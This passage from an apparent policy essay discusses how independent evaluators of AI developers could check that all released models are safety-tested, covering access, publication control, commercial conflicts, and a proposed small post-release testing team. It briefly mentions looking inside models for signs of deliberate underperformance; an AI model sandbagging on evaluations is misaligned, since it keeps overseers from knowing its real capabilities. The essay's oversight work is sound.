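Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have access to a company's code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. That is closer to what a completeness check would need, mainly because access to infrastructure shows which models are running. Evaluators also need enough time. For the earlier Hugging Face investigation, METR staff and a colleague from another nonprofit had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents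 to get through the material.

Evaluators also have to be free to report embarrassing omissions. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

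Commercial ties are another concern. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right, especially for a completeness check, because its most useful finding is one the company would prefer not to hear.

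### A small team that tests models after release

After their accidental run of GPT-5.2 Pro, Parv Mahajan and his co-author proposed that an existing organisation set up a team of one to three people to test new models soon after release. A more ambitious team would write new tests, look inside models for signs that they are deliberately underperforming, and explain the results to policymakers.

Such a team wouldn't need the developer's permission to look for undocumented models. It could watch the model names in the API, the settings in each app and the download pages, then test any model that has no safety report. It would have to check all of these sources, since OpenAI's changelog entry for GPT-5.2 left out the Pro version.

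The proposal is also fairly cheap. Even at the accidental run's price of $6,000, testing each of the 20 hypothetical releases once would cost $120,000, plus salaries. Mahajan and his co-author saw cost as the main obstacle but thought funders would be interested.

The team would miss internal models, restricted ones such as GPT-6 Cyber, and many silent updates. It would usually test with the developer's safeguards switched on, so refusals could hide a model's ability. The developer's terms of service might also restrict the work. People would already be using the model by the time the team had results, so the team could limit the harm from a bad release but not prevent the release.

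It also couldn't distinguish between a model the developer had left off its private register and one it had reviewed without publishing anything. A developer could solve this by publishing the register's entries for public models, with the snapshot, release date and tier of each. Anyone who then found an unlisted model in the API could report the omission the same day, without running any tests.
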